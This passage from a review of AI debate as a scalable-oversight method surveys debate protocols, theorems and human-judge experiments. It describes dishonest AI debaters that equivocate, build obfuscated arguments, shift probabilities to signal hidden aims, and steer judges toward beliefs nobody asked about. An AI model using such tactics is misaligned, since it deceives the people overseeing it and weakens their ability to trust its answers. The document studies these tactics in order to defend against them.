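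The researchers therefore structured the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote a short argument of two to four claims and raised objections to the other's. The next round was about a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round. This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent disputed the increase in displacement, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone. If the opponent disputed the spill, the debater used it to mean the ice and the air together. Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the debater could choose one after seeing which half the opponent attacked.

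### Cross-examination

Cross-examination takes away that choice. A debater may question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a claim, and quote the answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack. If it consistently says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the spill. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and a copy that gives one meaning 60% of the time and the other 40% would contradict itself within ten attempts over 99% of the time.

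Developers can easily copy an AI debater by running the same model again without the later messages. Human debaters had to imitate this by replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side.

Cross-examination also makes the judge's job easier. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught doing either should lose. This assumption may be false, but the honest equilibrium doesn't depend on it. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is honest whatever the judge does when both debaters lie. The assumption could matter more early in training, when both might lie often, and Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled what effect it would have then.

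Another rule deals with uncertainty. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever was closer will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano instead recommend scoring debaters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater scores 0.02 points less than the dishonest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points more when it is false, which averages to a lead of about 0.09 points.

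### Flaws that neither debater can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows what is wrong with the other side's argument. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often prevent an honest debater from finding the error by using an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate, although both know that its conclusion is false.

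The simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number chosen to be hard to factor. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because knowing would help to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again.

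People could build similar arguments about the physics puzzles. To do this, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats. The debater ends up either defending something true or relying on a large collection of plausible falsehoods.

A judge who makes no mistakes about individual steps may still be unable to tell a long argument with one false step from an honest one. If the argument has 1,000 steps, checking 50 at random will find the false one only 5% of the time. A slightly unreliable judge does worse. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

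They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw in it, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. Most later protocols rely on one of these conditions.

### Averaging over human answers

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, so her opponent, Bob, can examine each one. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it saves the judge's time and an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes. Both hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

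The protocol treats the judge as a human oracle whose answers may be random:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute to a random draw, which records a yes with the probability that Alice stated. Neither can control the result alone.
3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate.
4. People then answer that one question many times. Bob wins if the share of yes answers is far enough from Alice's figure, and otherwise Alice wins.
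5. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step stands.

For example, Alice might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. She excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed.

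Alice may still be slightly wrong at every step without Bob being able to prove it, so the theorem requires the computation to be stable. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question changes the probability of its final answer by less than Kδ. With K = 2, errors of at most five percentage points on every question change the final probability by less than ten points.

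Many arguments are less stable than this. If 100 steps must all be right and people are certain to approve each one, lowering each approval probability to 99% cuts the chance of a final yes from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. In contrast, the chance that a majority of 99 people says yes hardly changes if each person's chance of saying yes falls from 80% to 79%.

The theorem bounds the number of human answers by a constant times K², however many steps the argument has. The square appears because a less stable computation needs more precise estimates, and doubling the precision takes four times as many answers. The constant is huge. With K = 1, the published protocol allows Alice an error of about 1/600 and requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A looser tolerance of ten percentage points would need only about 100 answers, but the proof wouldn't cover it. Under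 the published protocol, the right side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

Averaging raters' answers removes random error but not shared error. If 75% of raters would wrongly call a sound study flawed, Alice has to report 75% to be safe from Bob's challenge, and asking more raters would only confirm that figure. In this protocol, an honest debater is one that correctly predicts the raters' answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

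### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial answer. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her under an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions.
2. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how common each one is.
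3. Whenever the debate needs the human answer to a question in this set, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

An honest Bob can use the rule to correct the judge's mistakes when Alice's statement is false, but a dishonest Bob can use it to introduce new mistakes when her statement is true. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

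In the earlier prime-counting example, the judge wrongly believes that 57 is prime. Suppose the rule lets Bob replace the judge's answer for one of the 64 numbers. If Alice falsely claims that there are 19 primes, Bob corrects the answer for 57 and wins. If she gives the true count of 18, Bob leaves the mistake in place and she still loses. But if she claims that there are at least 15, she wins, because the judge counts 19 and Bob can remove only one. The rule stops Alice from winning with a false count, but it also rejects true claims that depend on a single answer.

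Bob's set could be far too large to write down. One solution is to save a copy of Bob, which the post calls Cliff, at the start of the debate and ask him about each question as it arises. Cliff starts afresh each time, so he can't adapt his answers to how the debate is going. Developers can also show him a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't claim too many. If the limit is 1% and Cliff claims 3%, he would claim about 9 questions in a sample of 300, when the limit allows 3. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers are worth replacing, and this may be very hard.

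Wei Dai, who pointed out in the comments that ε is hard to measure without an answer key, also made an objection that seems harder to meet. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given program will eventually halt, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob can therefore replace every relevant answer without reaching his limit, and Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving replied but didn't address this example.

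The same could happen with human judges. If questions about passports make up 0.1% of what people are normally asked and ε is 1%, Bob can replace every answer about passports. Alice then can't win any debate that depends on those answers. Wei Dai assumed that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, and the version with Cliff works that way. Making Bob choose beforehand would probably help, since the judge's mistakes are the same whatever the debate is about. But an honest Bob would then have to know about all those mistakes in advance.

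Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, while manipulated people make predictable ones. A fixed ε also doesn't allow for debaters increasing the number of mistakes.

### Three later protocols

Doubly-efficient debate is impractical when the full argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer through efficient shortcuts that a person can't check, and that expanding each shortcut into checkable steps can take far more work than finding the answer did. Expanding only the disputed part takes less work but brings back obfuscated arguments. Three protocols address this problem by requiring the argument to be robust.

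| | Prover-estimator debate | Instance-optimal debate | Single-prover proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Small errors in sub-claims barely affect the conclusion | The same | The result survives changes to any fraction ε of the human answers |
| **Guarantee** | Alice is right on nearly all questions | Honesty is best on every question | False results rarely pass |
| **Why honesty pays** | Stackelberg equilibrium | Dominant strategy | Spot checks, with no opponent |
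| **Human answers needed** | One per debate | About ρᵈ | About 1/ε |

Here d is the number of levels at which Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in the level below. If each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, an error in one of those 50 reverses the majority, so ρ is 50.

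**Prover-estimator debate.** Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues first proposed this protocol in 2025 and describe it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues with that sub-claim until a person answers the last question.

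Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

An honest Alice faces the opposite problem, because Bob can give low probabilities to many true sub-claims. She can overcome this if her argument is stable. If every available argument is too sensitive, the protocol may reject a true answer.

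The guarantee uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob sees it before responding. For every dishonest strategy she might choose, Bob has a response that limits her gains and requires computing power comparable to hers. But his best response can depend on her strategy, so during training he has to adapt as her strategy changes. As mentioned earlier, this protocol's guarantee holds only on average.

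Noisy judges may be a problem here too. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can change her payoff by up to 1. Random errors in the final human answers could easily hide such a small incentive. Three of the present authors also found and corrected a mistake in the original proof's definition of stability.

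**Instance-optimal debate.** *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same class of problems but makes Bob's job simpler. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob then calculates the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is above ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

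Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If two-thirds of the studies supposedly support Alice but her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies don't really support it, and Bob can find one by picking at random with at least that probability. Over three levels, each debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/64, so 190 debates would catch her about 95% of the time or more. Checking everything could require about 970,000 human answers if each claim had 99 sub-claims.

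Each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does, so honesty is dominant and Bob doesn't have to adapt his strategy when Alice changes hers. The protocol is optimal in the sense that it has a matching lower bound for methods that treat human judgment as a black box, which they can query but not look inside. With ρ = 4 and three levels, any such method needs at least 58 human answers to be right at least 95% of the time. Better results would require further assumptions about how people judge.

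The proof assumes that the final human answers are correct. If people instead wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates, while a liar might lose only about 2.5%. A protocol that rejected Alice after one loss would then fail an honest Alice in 85% of 190-debate series. Asking three people and taking the majority would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% if their errors were independent, but it would not reduce errors they share.

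**Single-prover proofs.** Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use one AI system with no opponent, because they doubt that two systems will always be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. The system carries out a computation that uses human answers, and a verifier checks a few of those answers with real people. Cryptographic checks ensure that the system doesn't change its earlier claims or cheat in the steps between the questions.

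This works when the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result. If ε is 1%, a liar has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and a random check of 300 answers will miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

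Chen and colleagues argue that people should want robust computations anyway, since human judgment is prone to error. They suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Robustness can protect against shared errors if those errors affect few enough of the answers. But ε is a fraction of the answers in one computation, not of all possible questions. A judge who is wrong about 1% of questions overall could be wrong about most of the questions in a computation about passports. The spot checks wouldn't reveal this, because the people asked would share the judge's false belief.

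### What else the judge learns

An honest debater may have many ways to win, even if all the final answers are correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) is about what debaters might do with that freedom. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater could select evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. The verdict would be right and every statement accurate, but the debater would also have influenced what the judge thinks about the maintenance. The paper calls an aim like this, pursued in addition to winning, a latent objective.

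A debater rewarded only for winning has no incentive to choose one argument over another that wins equally often, so any other preference it has, however slight, can decide which one it uses.

In the paper's analysis of doubly-efficient debate, Alice's stated probabilities need to be accurate only within a tolerance, so she can raise them all slightly to signal one thing or lower them all to signal another. If the shift is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. The amount of information she can convey grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift.

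With the protocol's own numbers, this channel looks narrow. For K = 1, the paper guarantees that Alice's chance of winning stays nearly the same if she shifts each probability by less than 1/2,400. With shifts that small, she would need about six million steps to reveal a large part of what she wants to. The bridge example is probably a more serious concern, because choosing which true facts to mention gives a debater much more freedom than adjusting a probability in the fourth decimal place.

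As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge Alice's average error over many steps, since random errors tend to cancel out but a consistent shift doesn't. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while one who uses a large enough shift wins less than 1% of the time. To catch the shifts that the original rule lets through, the check has to cover more than 256 steps, which means more work for the judge. The check wouldn't help with the bridge, since no individual fact about the maintenance is inaccurate.

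### What a safety case has to assume

In UK AISI's safety-case sketch, much would still depend on the judge even if the protocol worked. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. Developers would train the agent by debate until they could argue that it is honest in all but a small fraction of cases.

The argument involves an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which the debaters explore every argument and reply and the judge rules on each path. Developers would have to show that trained debaters reach nearly the same answers as this exhaustive debate, and that those answers are mostly true. The protocols above help only with the first task. Irving points out that systematic human bias can make the exhaustive debate itself unsafe, in which case trained debaters who matched it would reproduce its wrong answers. Some protocols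 may reduce this problem by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error, which is the aim of the rejection rule.

In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so the assumption about human input must limit both people's systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors about people. If people are wrong about 2% of the relevant questions and the model gets their judgments wrong on another 1%, up to 3% of its answers could be wrong.

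UK AISI expects judges' random errors to average out during training. This is plausible if there are enough verdicts and honesty doesn't reduce a debater's reward, since random flips weaken the incentive to be honest without reversing it. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but people may make different mistakes in subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, researchers could test for known biases but might miss others.

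Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either. In the earlier debate trees, the tolerable rate ranged from 38% to well under 1%, depending largely on how many good replies the honest side had. UK AISI describes good human input as one of the hardest parts of the case.

The sketch makes the problem easier by excluding questions about values, on the grounds that people should be less biased about AI research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is less optimistic about research on AI safety. It warns that AI agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with human errors less useful. It also predicts that different agents' outputs will be more correlated than different people's, because the agents share weights and training data. If the simulated judge came from the same model as the debaters, it might well share their blind spots.

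UK AISI also proposes running several debates on each finished research paper, with a version of the model debating, and using the paper only if it passes every time. This would catch a false claim that passed once by luck, but not one that relied on a mistake the judge always makes.

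## What experiments with human judges show

All of these designs need an estimate of how often people judge correctly after hearing both sides. Researchers have run experiments on this since 2022, and the first results were discouraging.

### Early failures and a turnaround

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 194 paid online workers answered questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with 90 seconds per question. In one condition, workers saw only the story. In another, they also saw short extracts that a writer had chosen to support each of two answers. In a third, they saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made workers more accurate, but the arguments didn't help further.

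One possible reason was that neither argument addressed the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 75% of the time without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

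Debate began to help when experimenters hid the story from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, to take turns debating and judging. Debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a similar experiment with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

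### Why the hidden text matters

Judges who haven't read the story start with little information and almost no mistaken beliefs about it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, and those given five minutes were right three-quarters of the time without seeing any arguments.

The software also checked the debaters' quotes against the text, so debaters could omit passages but not invent them. The experiments therefore resemble the economic models in which speakers can hide facts but can't fake them, and in which the speakers' opposed interests protect even a naive listener. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Many questions that matter for AI oversight have no such text to quote from.

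These judges could have understood the evidence but didn't have access to it. A person supervising a much more capable system may not understand the evidence even when they can see it. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when neither side had hidden information. The later reading experiments also had longer exchanges than Parrish's, so the hidden text probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

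About two dozen of Michael's debates ended in a wrong verdict, and the researchers recorded the causes of each, often more than one. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, in 29% the liar appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. These look like inattention, bias and a failure to think ahead, and they occurred even in a favourable setting. In 46%, though, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

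High accuracy can also mean that the liars were bad at lying. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. Judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). When human consultants lied, judges were right only 60% of the time.

### Judges who start with an opinion

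In the reading experiments, judges had no reason to favour either answer. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics that many people would start out wrong about. Their 507 participants considered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general claim, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Then they chose between two more specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

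One pair of specific claims was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market (true), or funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable (false). Participants in the main debate condition read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with each turn limited to 100 words, and then chose again. Each person judged only one debate.

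| | Stayed right | Changed from wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 34 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 23 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Consultancy and debate corrected similar shares of the people who started out wrong, 41% and 35%. But consultancy also persuaded 44% of the people who started out right to switch to the wrong answer, compared with 11% for debate. The main benefit of having an opponent was that more people with the right answer kept it.

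The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the honest side's lead over the dishonest side was not. With 92 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval around the honest side's 57.6% win rate runs from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment can't rule out that lying was the better strategy.

The average also covers two very different groups. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who began with the true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the false one. The second group still chose the false answer 56% of the time, though this figure is rough because there were only 45 of them. If it held up, a debater facing people like this would do better to lie, even though debate more than doubled their accuracy.

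The researchers chose which claims the debaters defended. The debaters had no training against these judges and didn't know what the judges believed.

### A second test, on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which they heard from only one AI.

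Carro's gain of 16.3 percentage points looks much larger than Rahman's 6.9, but most of the difference comes from where the judges started. In Rahman's debates, judges who started out right stayed right 85% of the time, and judges who started out wrong changed their minds 45% of the time. The corresponding figures in Carro's debates were 89% and 35%. If 63.2% of Carro's judges had started out right and they had switched at the same rates, they would have finished at

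0.632 × 0.89 + 0.368 × 0.35 = 69%,

almost the same as Rahman's. So the two experiments agree fairly well on how debate changes minds, despite using different topics, models and participants.

Debate helped the two groups in Rahman's study equally, by about 7 points each. The paper emphasises that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by only 4.7 among sceptics, but the difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics slightly more accurate. The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62%, so a person's general outlook on the pandemic barely predicted whether they would be wrong about a particular claim. This made the study a milder test of the effect of mistaken beliefs than Carro's.

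Judges' confidence in their first answer made more difference. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with less than 40% confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with more than 70%.

In the consultancies, those judges had no opposing debater to help them. When the consultant argued for a false answer, judges who had started out right kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

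### Related claims and confident verdicts

Some of a judge's errors are related, so it matters whether correcting one belief also corrects others. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking about a related claim after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of the 89 people in this condition, 50.6% were right about the first claim before the debate and 58.4% were right about the related claim afterwards.

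This result is hopeful, but it isn't significantly better than guessing, and the two figures are for different questions. The experiment also made transfer easier than it would normally be, because the researchers told debaters to keep their arguments consistent with the general claim. The debate about the ban was therefore partly a debate about whether supersonic airliners had ever flown.

UK AISI asks in its research agenda whether developers should give more weight to confident raters. In a pool of Carro's debate judges, 61% of verdicts were right. Among the 28% of verdicts given with a reported confidence of at least 85, 75% were right. Keeping only those would raise the honest side's lead from 22 points to 50, so a system would need only about a fifth as many verdicts to learn that honesty wins more often, which roughly makes up for discarding the rest. However, the discarded verdicts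 are probably on the harder questions, in which case the system would get little training on those.

Judges' confidence predicts their accuracy less well after a consultancy than after a debate. In consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell. Even in Michael's debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

### AI judges are not a substitute

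Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to stand in for human judges, so Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

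To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The accuracy of people with the same false belief had risen from 20% to 44%. The models may have been staying in character, since the instructions asked them to answer from the assigned perspective, though also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

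Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right about 78% of the time after debate, compared with 70% for the people. But the AI judges agreed with the people they were imitating only 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time, so the AI judges reproduced very little of the pattern of human mistakes. A developer who tested a protocol on them would learn little about which lies persuade people.

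### What a panel of judges is worth

A panel can reduce error, but only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of n judges is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) works out the variance of the share of correct votes:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent judges the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The panel's vote share is therefore as steady as that of

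n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 101 | 101 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.95, seven judges are worth about one independent judge. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges.

The formula measures how steady the vote is, not whether the majority is right. In an invented example, each judge in one group has an 88% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 52% chance on the other half. In a second group, the chance is 79% on four-fifths of the questions and 34% on the rest. Both groups are right 70% of the time on average and have a correlation of 0.15. But a very large panel from the first group is right on every question, while one from the second is wrong on a fifth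 of them. *Odds Law* proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member does worse than a coin flip.

Several recent papers estimate the correlation for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even a unanimous vote of ten such judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Yang, Hou and Yang's *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) each asked one model the same question repeatedly.

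| Source | Votes | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | about 1 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | 10 from one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |

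Using different models helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still did better than any single member, so two or three effective votes are worth having. The formula is only approximate when some judges err much more often than others, because it describes the variance of raw errors exactly only if every judge's errors vary equally (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

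### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and calculated how the groups would have voted. Majority votes went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after. Votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These 19-point gains are larger than the 13 points the same people gained individually, but the arithmetic of majority voting may explain the difference. Majority voting raises accuracy that is above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. If individuals went from 45% to 58%, independent groups of three would go from 43% to 62%, which is very close to what happened. Weighting by confidence produced two more correct groups out of 72.

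The votes don't show how independent the judges were. Groups whose members always agreed would have finished at 58% in this example instead of 62%, and that 4-point difference is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 11 points with only 72 groups.

After debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but only 42% of the time in groups where most had started with the false one. A larger panel wouldn't fix this. If each member has a 44% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 101 will be right only about 11% of the time, even if their remaining errors are independent. A developer would instead have to find judges with different beliefs, which requires knowing which beliefs matter for the question.

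UK AISI also asks whether judges should discuss their verdicts. In Carro's experiment, accuracy among 127 people rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate. They then talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes. The discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but left their accuracy about the same, at 62%.

Discussion can do harm when it leads judges in the minority to join the majority, as it did in AI panels made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges switched 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

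Across these panels of three, the pressure to conform didn't favour the truth. Minority judges with the true general belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any design.

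*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that correlated errors can also change the best voting threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than another, so a simple majority may not be the best rule. For instance, a developer especially worried about rewarding lies could discard any verdict on which the panel was closely split.

### What the verdicts leave open

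These experiments measure how often the honest side wins with a given set of arguments. In the logit formula with bias, that win rate depends on the judge's precision, the truth edge and the bias, so a single percentage isn't enough to estimate each one.

If the truth edge is set at 1, a judge with no bias and a precision of about 0.3 would side with the honest debater about 58% of the time, in line with the 57.6% from Carro's debates. So would a judge with a precision of 3 and a bias of 0.9 in favour of the lie. The two judges need different remedies. Doubling the first judge's precision would raise the honest side's win rate to 65%. For the second judge, the priority is to remove the bias, which would raise the win rate to 95%.

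The two judges also differ in how much a better liar could gain. If a debater found a trick that added another 0.2 to the bias, the lie would win 44% of the time with the first judge and 57% with the second, so only the second judge would give the debaters a reason to lie.

Knowing the judges' first answers helps a little in separating the effect of truth from that of prior belief. Suppose an answer's side gains a fixed amount in log-odds if the judge already believed it, and another fixed amount if it is true. The switching rates in Carro's debates then imply 0.8 for truth and 1.4 for prior belief, and those in Rahman's imply 0.8 and 1.0. In both experiments, prior belief counted for more than truth. But the truth estimate is still the product of precision and truth edge, and the prior belief estimate is the product of precision and bias. Both estimates also assume that judges who started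 out right had no other advantage, when some of them surely knew more about the topic.

The ratings that Khan and colleagues gave their AI debaters have the same limitation. They calculated them with chess's Elo system, a logit formula that depends only on the gap between two ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, but that gap can result from much better arguments and a careless judge or from slightly better arguments and a careful judge.

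The experiments also don't show what happens at equilibrium. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a strong dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters didn't find. The best evidence against that possibility comes from Khan's AI judges. When the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, debaters improved more at defending true answers than false ones, and judges became more accurate. Consultants improved more at defending false answers. But 16 attempts is a very small search compared with training, and the debaters still had to use real quotes and defend the answer they were given.

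### An experiment that could separate the errors

Experimenters could measure a judge's precision by changing the truth edge by known amounts. They could use hidden texts again and limit how many relevant extracts each side may quote. In an invented example, the honest side wins 60% of debates when it has one more extract than the liar and 80% when it has three more. The log-odds of an honest win rise from 0.4 to 1.4, or about 0.5 per extract, which is the judge's precision when the truth edge is measured in extracts. If the formula is right, an advantage of five extracts should produce a win rate of about 91%.

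The next step is to let the liar use jargon in half of the debates. If the honest side's win rates drop to 45% and 69%, its log-odds of winning have fallen by 0.6 in both cases. At 0.5 per extract, the jargon is worth about 1.2 extracts. Reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 45% takes about 170 verdicts in each condition, nearly twice as many as Carro and colleagues had in their main debate condition. Letting only the honest side use jargon, and then both sides, would show whether the effects cancel.

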